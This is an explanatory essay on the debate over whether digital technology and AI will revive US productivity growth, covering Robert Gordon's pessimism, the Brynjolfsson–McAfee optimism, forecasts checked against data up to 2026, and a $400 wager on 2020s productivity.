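The Economist takes its argument about exponential growth from a fable that the computer scientist Ray Kurzweil likes to tell. A king agrees to pay a debt in rice, with one grain on the first square of a chessboard and double the amount on each square after that. After n squares he has paid 2ⁿ − 1 grains. If a grain weighs 25 milligrams, the first 32 squares hold only about 100 tonnes. The first 54 hold about 450m tonnes, close to the world's annual production, and the full board would take about a thousand years of harvests.

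Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT apply the chessboard fable to computers in their e-book *Race Against the Machine*. Under Moore's law, a chip's computing power doubles every 18 months, so the first half of the board takes 48 years. The Economist says that on the second half each new step is as powerful as all the earlier ones combined. But this is true of every square. For example, the fourth holds eight grains and the first three hold seven in total. The second half is special only because the pile has become large compared with something outside the board, such as the world's rice harvest.

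For computers, the equivalent of the harvest would be the computing power needed for a valuable task such as driving. A small improvement may turn a computer that is useless for the task into one worth a great deal. This is a good reason to expect surprises, but the fable gives no basis for predicting when they will come or how much they will add to output.

Chips were also improving exponentially between 1972 and 1996, when output per hour grew much more slowly than it had before. Moore's law implies 16 doublings over that period, or a 65,000-fold increase in computing power. A constant rate of doubling cannot explain why productivity growth then rose, or why it fell again after 2004.

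One explanation of Solow's paradox also applies here. Computers kept a small share of income because the price of computing fell almost as fast as its quantity rose. Basu and Fernald estimate that computers earned 1.22% of income in American private business outside farming in 1990 and 1.00% in 2004, while Moore's law implies a more than 600-fold increase in computing power over the same years. With a 1% share, an input that doubles every 18 months adds about half a percentage point a year to growth, a useful but steady contribution. To add more, computing has to earn a larger share of income by taking on new kinds of work. Software was doing this, and its share rose from 1.00% to 2.18%.

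Exponential growth alone does not impress Gordon, because an economy that grows by 2% a year is growing exponentially too. He argues that people use computing until the last unit is worth only what it costs, so as data become free, additional data become almost worthless. But the total value of computing can be high even if the last unit is worth little. Tap water is also very cheap, and Gordon considers running water one of the greatest improvements in history.

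Gordon also has evidence that the computer boom had faded. The price of information technology, adjusted for performance, fell by 15% in 1998 but by barely 1% in 2012. Byrne and colleagues cast doubt on part of this evidence. They found that chips were still improving quickly and that the official price index for microprocessors may have missed much of the fall. Gordon adds that the industry's share of American manufacturing peaked at 8.5% in 2000 and was back to 3% by 2013. However, most of these products are made in Asia, so the decline is weak evidence of how useful they are.

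### Driverless cars, robots and 3D printing

The Economist's best example of sudden progress is the driverless car. In 2004 DARPA, the American military's research agency, offered $1m to the team whose vehicle could complete a 240km course fastest, but no vehicle finished. By August 2012 Google's cars had driven about half a million kilometres in tests without an accident. The magazine thought a revolution in transport might arrive within ten years. It also mentioned 3D printers that might one day make human tissue, Japanese robots for looking after the elderly, and software that searches legal documents or writes simple news reports.

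Gordon had earlier called the driverless car "bizarre ground for optimism". Passengers still have to make the journey, so they gain little by not driving, and deaths per mile had already fallen tenfold since 1950. In the 2014 paper, Gordon sees more potential in driverless trucks, but truck drivers are a small part of the workforce and driving is only half their job, since they also carry parcels to the door and stack supermarket shelves.

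The Free Exchange post cites Gordon's remarks on cars as an example of assuming that nothing else will change. A driverless car can carry a blind passenger or travel empty to collect its next passenger, and families might share cars instead of owning them. Past improvements in safety also do not limit future ones. Still, these benefits might hardly appear in Gordon's productivity figures. Most people are not paid for the time they spend driving to work, so an easier commute would not raise output per hour.

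Gordon's main argument about robots is that manufacturing is too small a share of the American economy for them to raise overall growth much. Manufacturing productivity had grown well since General Motors introduced an industrial robot in 1961, but manufacturing's share of the economy fell from 28% in 1953 to 11% in 2010. Even if robots added three percentage points to annual productivity growth in manufacturing, growth in the whole economy would rise by only about a third of a point.

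Robots would therefore have to spread to other work, and Gordon expected this to take decades. Baxter, a $25,000 robot that attracted much attention at the time, could do some human tasks as long as it stood in one place. Warehouse robots could fetch books, but people still had to pack them. These limits were real in 2013, but they do not show how long overcoming them would take.

Gordon was also doubtful about 3D printing, which he thought would suit design laboratories and single items such as dental crowns but would lose the economies of mass production. Cowen, quoted in the Free Exchange post, saw it mainly as a way to save on transport. Gordon dismissed most uses of "big data" as a contest in which companies take customers from each other. He noted that 25 employees at the airline JetBlue oversaw the computers that allocated cheap and expensive seats, and often had to overrule them.

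Gordon's replies are weakest on the legal and journalistic software. This software does office work, so the small size of manufacturing is no objection to it, and searching documents faster saves labour even if rivals do the same. Gordon discusses artificial intelligence under the same heading as small robots, but mostly considers the physical tasks robots could not do. The Economist does not estimate how much labour the software would save.

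Some of Gordon's critics thought it was pointless to judge future inventions. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argued that nobody could forecast them. Gordon replied that people often had. In 1863 Jules Verne imagined cars with gas combustion engines, and in 1900 the Ladies' Home Journal predicted air conditioning and something very like television. But by Gordon's account, the 1939 World's Fair in New York anticipated the kitchens and motorways of the 1950s and missed the computer, so a forecast based on its exhibits would have left out the entire third industrial revolution.

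### Jobs and institutions

Towards the end of the briefing, The Economist accepts that health care, education and government, where productivity is hard to raise, had grown as a share of the economy. It then reports Brynjolfsson and McAfee's opposite worry, that computers might improve so quickly that many people lose their jobs. They believed technology and globalisation had already held down incomes and reduced jobs for people with moderate skills. The magazine ends by suggesting the main danger may be institutions too rigid to cope with revolutionary change.

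The briefing also describes a more hopeful model by Daron Acemoglu, Gino Gancia and Fabrizio Zilibotti. At first, rich countries send low-skilled work abroad and the wage gap at home widens. As wages rise in the poorer countries, moving work there becomes less attractive, so firms put more effort into innovation at home and the gap narrows again.

The productivity figures gave little support to fears of mass automation. If machines were replacing workers quickly while output held up, output per hour would be rising fast, but it had not been since 2004. The Economist does not contradict itself, because its worry is about the future, but slow productivity growth makes automation a less convincing explanation for the job losses and stagnant incomes just before the briefing. Gordon agreed with Mokyr that two centuries of labour-saving machines had not caused mass unemployment.

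### The TED exchange and the online debate

The two sides met at the TED conference in Long Beach, California, in February 2013. Gordon (2013), in *The death of innovation, the end of growth*, concentrated on four headwinds: debt, inequality, ageing and education. Brynjolfsson (2013), in *The key to growth?*, argued for the optimists that electricity had raised productivity only after a second generation of managers redesigned their factories, and that productivity had grown faster in 2001–10 than in the decade before. The years 2001–10 include the end of the computer boom, which Gordon assigns to the earlier period of faster growth.

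Brynjolfsson also said that official statistics missed about $300 billion of free online goods and services, roughly 2% of American GDP. Even if all of it had appeared within ten years, it would have added only about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth, while the slowdown after 2004 was more than one point. Gordon later pointed out that GDP had always missed a great deal, such as the benefit of clearing horse manure from city streets. Free services can explain a slowdown only if statisticians are missing more than they used to.

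In the discussion, Gordon asked whether a machine could match the variety of things a person does, given that a robot could not even board a plane to give a talk. Brynjolfsson replied that machines were most useful when they worked differently from people and alongside them. The organiser then asked the audience to choose between indoor plumbing and the internet. Plumbing won by about 60 to 40. That was much closer than the result Gordon usually got when he asked people to choose between plumbing and only the gadgets of the past ten years. Far more of the audience expected progress to speed up than to slow down.

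In June, The Economist held an online debate on the motion "Technological change is accelerating", moderated by Ryan Avent. McAfee spoke in favour and Gordon against. Kiesling (2013), a colleague of Gordon's, summarises the arguments in a blog post, *Economist Debate on Technological Progress*. McAfee said that a few decades were too short to judge digital technology, and that many of its benefits were hard to capture in economic statistics.

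Kiesling thought Gordon's most effective point was that only about 7% of consumer spending goes on audio, video and computing, including phone and cable bills. About 70% goes on services such as rent, medical care, restaurants and haircuts, which Gordon thought recent technology had hardly changed. But spending on a technology is a poor guide to its importance. Households also spend only a small part of their budgets on electricity, which is central to Gordon's own argument. Kiesling added that regulation was holding back innovation in some of those services, including medicine and finance.

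McAfee won the readers' vote by 71% to 29%. Gordon complained afterwards that optimists rarely explained what progress was supposed to be accelerating from. He argued that the motion, taken literally, meant that productivity had grown faster in 2003–13 than in 1993–2003 and would grow faster still in 2013–23. By his figures, the first claim was false. But the motion was about technology, which can improve faster while productivity growth slows, so readers could accept all of Gordon's statistics and still vote for McAfee.

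Kiesling sided with McAfee but thought the question was unhelpful. She argued that technological change comes and goes, so its rate at any one moment reveals little, and that many improvements in quality and convenience never appear in productivity statistics. She preferred to ask which laws, customs and other institutions best help people turn new ideas into useful products.

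## What happened to both sides' forecasts by late 2026

The forecast in Gordon's 2014 paper is easier to check than the curve he drew in 2012. He predicted that in the 25 to 40 years after 2007, labour productivity would grow by 1.3% a year and output per person by 0.9%. The optimists in the briefing gave no growth rate, only reasons to expect a recovery and some predictions about particular machines.

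### Gordon's growth rates

News reports about American productivity usually give the figure for nonfarm business, meaning private firms outside farming. Gordon (2018) uses the total economy, which also includes government, charities and households. Nonfarm business accounts for about 76% of GDP, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Measured productivity rises slowly in much of the rest of the economy, partly because statisticians value a lot of government output at what it costs to produce.

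If productivity did not grow outside nonfarm business, productivity growth in the total economy would be about 76% of growth in nonfarm business. Gordon's 1.3% for the total economy would then correspond to about 1.7% in the official headline figure for nonfarm business.

| Period | Nonfarm business, % a year | Rough equivalent for the total economy, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
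| End of 2019 to mid-2026 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Whole period | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Gordon's forecast | 1.7 | 1.3 |

On this rough conversion, Gordon was a little too optimistic about the years up to 2019 and too pessimistic about the years since, and the two errors cancel out. If productivity in the rest of the economy grew by 0.5% a year, the average would be 1.4%, still close to his forecast. The forecast has at least six years left to run. If nonfarm business productivity kept growing at its recent pace of 2.1% a year until the end of 2032, the average for the total economy since 2007 would be about 1.4%, not far from his forecast.

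Gordon's forecast for output per person looks less accurate since 2019. He expected output per hour to grow by 1.3% a year but output per person by only 0.9%, because hours worked per person would fall by 0.4% a year as the baby-boomers retired. Total hours in nonfarm business rose by 0.4% a year between the end of 2019 and mid-2026. If the population grew by about 0.6% a year, hours per person fell by only 0.2% a year, and output per person rose by roughly 1.4% a year.

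Gordon and Krugman also worried about who would receive the gains, and recent figures support their concern. In the second quarter of 2026, workers' share of nonfarm business output was 52.8%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Over the year, output per hour rose 2.2%, while hourly pay fell 0.1% after inflation. However, Gordon used the share of the top 1% rather than workers' share, and a burst of inflation can depress real pay for a year.

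### The lag and the financial crisis

The Economist had argued that computer investment takes five to 15 years to raise productivity, so investment made by 2004 should have done so by 2019. In *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026), a paper for the Washington think tank Economic Innovation Group, Syverson puts productivity growth in the 2010s at about 1.5% a year, roughly half the rate of 1995–2004. McAfee, Brynjolfsson's co-author, reports in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* (2026) that Gordon's own figure for the decade was only 1.1%. The early web may have kept growth from falling further, but it did not produce a second surge on the magazine's timetable.

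Syverson allows for a longer delay. With Brynjolfsson and the economist Daniel Rock, he has argued that productivity follows a "J-curve" after a major invention. Measured productivity first dips and later overshoots, because of the same uncounted spending on reorganisation that Basu and Fernald described. Syverson and his colleagues found that the dip could last well over a decade. Such a dip may have occurred in the 2010s, but a theory that allows such long delays is hard to test, because a slow decade is compatible with both a great technology and a disappointing one.

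The evidence gives little support to the leader's claim that the economic crisis caused most of the slowdown since 2004. Growth had weakened before the crisis began, as the briefing itself reported, and stayed low for a decade after the recession ended. The crisis could still have prolonged the slowdown by discouraging investment, and Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) note that weak innovation and weak investment can reinforce each other.

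### Driverless cars, printers and software

The Economist was right that driverless cars would work but too hopeful about how quickly they would spread. In January 2013 it suggested that they might transform transport within ten years. By January 2023, Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, was selling driverless rides in parts of Phoenix, but hardly anyone elsewhere could buy one. In late 2026, driverless taxis operate in several American cities, but people still drive nearly all other cars.

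3D printing has developed much as Gordon expected. In both 2023 and 2026, its main uses were prototypes, specialised parts and custom items such as dental work, while printed organs were still being researched. Neither printers nor robots have had a visible effect on overall factory productivity. Gordon had doubted that robots could lift the whole economy from a sector as small as manufacturing, but productivity hardly grew even within that sector. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, manufacturing output per hour grew by 0.1% a year from 2007 to 2019 and by 0.5% a year after that. In mid-2026 it was 0.4% above its 2017 level.

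The magazine's best forecast was that software would progress from routine text to analysis. In January 2023 ChatGPT had been out for about two months, and three years later AI was doing original mathematics. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) cite the apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as an example of AI speeding up research. They also cite evidence that new models can complete increasingly long programming tasks. But they find that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

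Even firms that use AI may gain less than its abilities suggest. The California law firm Wilson Sonsini uses AI to adapt standard contracts for cloud services, but a lawyer still reviews every one, according to Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom*. The firm's head of innovation compared this to supervising a new employee, who slows everyone down at first. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, calls such checking a "verification tax". The net saving is the time AI saves on drafting minus the time people spend checking the draft.

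Frey's evidence is mixed. An AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support workers by about 14% on average, and mostly helped beginners. Experienced programmers working on their own projects took about 19% longer with AI than without it. They used tools from early 2025, and AI has become much better at programming since, so that result is weak evidence about 2026. Checking AI's work still takes a lot of effort where mistakes are serious or hard to spot, as in much legal work.

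The briefing also reported Brynjolfsson and McAfee's worry that computers would improve so quickly that many people would lose their jobs. Carollo and colleagues find that AI's effects on the labour market have so far been small and mixed, with some evidence of an effect on people early in their careers. McAfee expects AI to spread quickly but does not expect it to cause lasting mass unemployment.

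### Is AI already raising productivity?

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times that the gains from AI were now visible. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports his estimate that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the average of the previous decade. A revision had just cut the estimate of jobs added that year from 584,000 to 181,000, but the economy had kept growing, so each worker must have been producing more. Brynjolfsson saw the start of a "harvest phase" on the J-curve, though he said several more periods of strong growth were needed to confirm it. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, was unconvinced and adapted Solow's line: "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data."

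The official figures were lower than Brynjolfsson's estimate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts productivity growth at 2.1% for 2025, or 2.5% from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. Growth was faster in 2024, at 3.0%, which makes it harder to argue that a take-off began in 2025.

Productivity rose at a strong annual rate of 3.6% in the most recent quarter, the third of 2026, Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported. But quarterly rates vary widely, ranging from −0.9% to 5.2% in 2025. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, productivity grew by a more ordinary 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

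Syverson finds that growth has averaged about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, but doubts that AI alone caused the acceleration. Spending on AI was still small when it began, and Americans had been changing jobs and starting businesses at an unusual rate. Industries that had adopted more AI by 2025 tended to contribute more to the acceleration, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance. The main exception is retail, which sped up a great deal with little AI. The correlation more than doubles without retail, though Syverson admits that leaving out an industry that doesn't fit the pattern puts him on "thin statistical ice".

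Carollo and colleagues likewise conclude that AI's effect on total productivity has been small and that the recent improvement mostly predates generative AI, the kind that writes text and code. They still think large and lasting effects are likely. Rock, whom McAfee quotes, thinks the productivity figures now reflect the machine learning of the 2010s and that the effects of generative AI are still to come. That would fit the timing of the improvement, but McAfee gives no measurements to support it.

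The economist Philip Luck offers a more sceptical explanation in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. He argues that firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and have since let the surplus shrink, which raises output per hour without any new technology. After 2022, growth in hours worked did slow most in the industries that had held on to the most workers. None of six measures of exposure to AI predicted which industries would slow most.

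Luck's industry figures for productivity stop in 2024, so they cannot rule out a later effect. His explanation also fits productivity growth since 2022 better than growth since 2019. Keeping surplus workers lowers productivity at first, and shedding them raises it again, so the two effects should roughly cancel out over the whole cycle. Yet productivity growth has averaged 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous cycle.

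The lowest number in the dispute comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. Its measure of total factor productivity, adjusted for how hard firms are using their workers and machines, rose by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to CSIS. Output per hour rose by roughly 2.5% over the same period. Frey gives 0.2% for the San Francisco measure at the end of 2025 but describes it as labour productivity, which makes the contrast with the headline figures look stranger than it is. The two measures are related like this:

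Growth in output per hour ≈ α × growth in capital per hour + effect of better-skilled workers + effect of more intensive use + growth in adjusted total factor productivity

Suppose output per hour grows by 2.5%, capital per hour grows by 3%, and α, the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, is one third. Capital then accounts for 1 percentage point of the growth in output. If better skills add 0.2 points and busier offices and factories add 1.2, adjusted total factor productivity grows by only the remaining 0.1%.

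A country's labour productivity can therefore grow rapidly while the adjusted measure barely grows. Building data centres, for example, raises output per hour by adding capital. But Luck finds that capital growth has also slowed, so investment probably doesn't explain all of the present gap.

The adjusted measure is closer to what the briefing meant by innovation, while Gordon's forecast concerns output per hour, whatever its source. A single year of the adjusted measure is weak evidence because economists have to infer how intensively firms are working. Syverson says total factor productivity shows the same patterns as labour productivity over the longer period, but he does not say whether this holds after adjusting for intensity of use.

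### The bet

Gordon and Brynjolfsson have a $400 bet on productivity growth in the 2020s. Brynjolfsson wins if it averages more than 1.8% a year in private nonfarm business from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. On the rough conversion above, Gordon's 2014 forecast implies about 1.7%, just below the threshold.

Brynjolfsson is well ahead. Productivity grew by 2.1% a year from the end of 2019 to mid-2026, and the strong third quarter brings the average to nearly 2.2%, or about 14.6 percentage points over six and three-quarter years. An average of 1.8% over ten years requires 18 points, which leaves about 3.4 for the remaining 13 quarters, or roughly 1% a year. The 1.1% that Gordon quoted for the 2010s would be just enough for Brynjolfsson to win.

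A recession or a revision could still change the result. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked, which raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%. In September the bureau put growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.4%, but two months later the figure appeared as 2.1% in 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026). If revisions lowered the average so far by 0.1 points, the rate Brynjolfsson needs for the rest of the period would rise by about 0.2 points. Fourteen forecasters answering Metaculus' *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* at one point gave him a 66% chance.

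The bet counts productivity growth from any cause, so Brynjolfsson could win because of new businesses and a tight labour market, even if Gordon is right about AI.

### What Gordon and Cowen now expect

Gordon had not changed his mind when Marketplace interviewed him in March 2025. "It's not going to be a revolution," he said of AI. He expected it to raise productivity, but less than electricity or computers had, and doubted that it could automate enough of people's work to make a large difference. He compared AI with smartphones and apps, which had arrived during two decades of modest growth and which he considered minor next to the change from horses to trucks. He said he would be happy for the economy if AI surprised him.

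In unSILOed Podcast's *Measuring Labor Productivity*, Gordon argues that ChatGPT will have little effect on people who work in mines, farms and factories, because they make objects rather than text or images. This is plausible, but it fits poorly with his earlier argument about robots. If manufacturing is too small for robots to transform the economy, it is also too small for chatbots' limited effect there to matter much. Most Americans work in services, where jobs involve producing far more text.

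Cowen expects somewhat more from AI, but not a boom. In a January 2026 interview, summarised in TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2026), he predicted that AI would add half a percentage point a year to American growth and said a full point was possible. He described about half the economy, including government, higher education and much of health care, as "perpetually sluggish". In those sectors he expects AI to save people some time without much changing how they work. The industries that adopt it fastest, such as software, also tend to become a smaller part of the economy as they grow more efficient. An extra half point a year would make the economy about 5% larger after a decade than it would otherwise be. Added to the productivity growth of the 2010s, it would bring the rate to about 2%, a point below that of the 1995–2004 boom.
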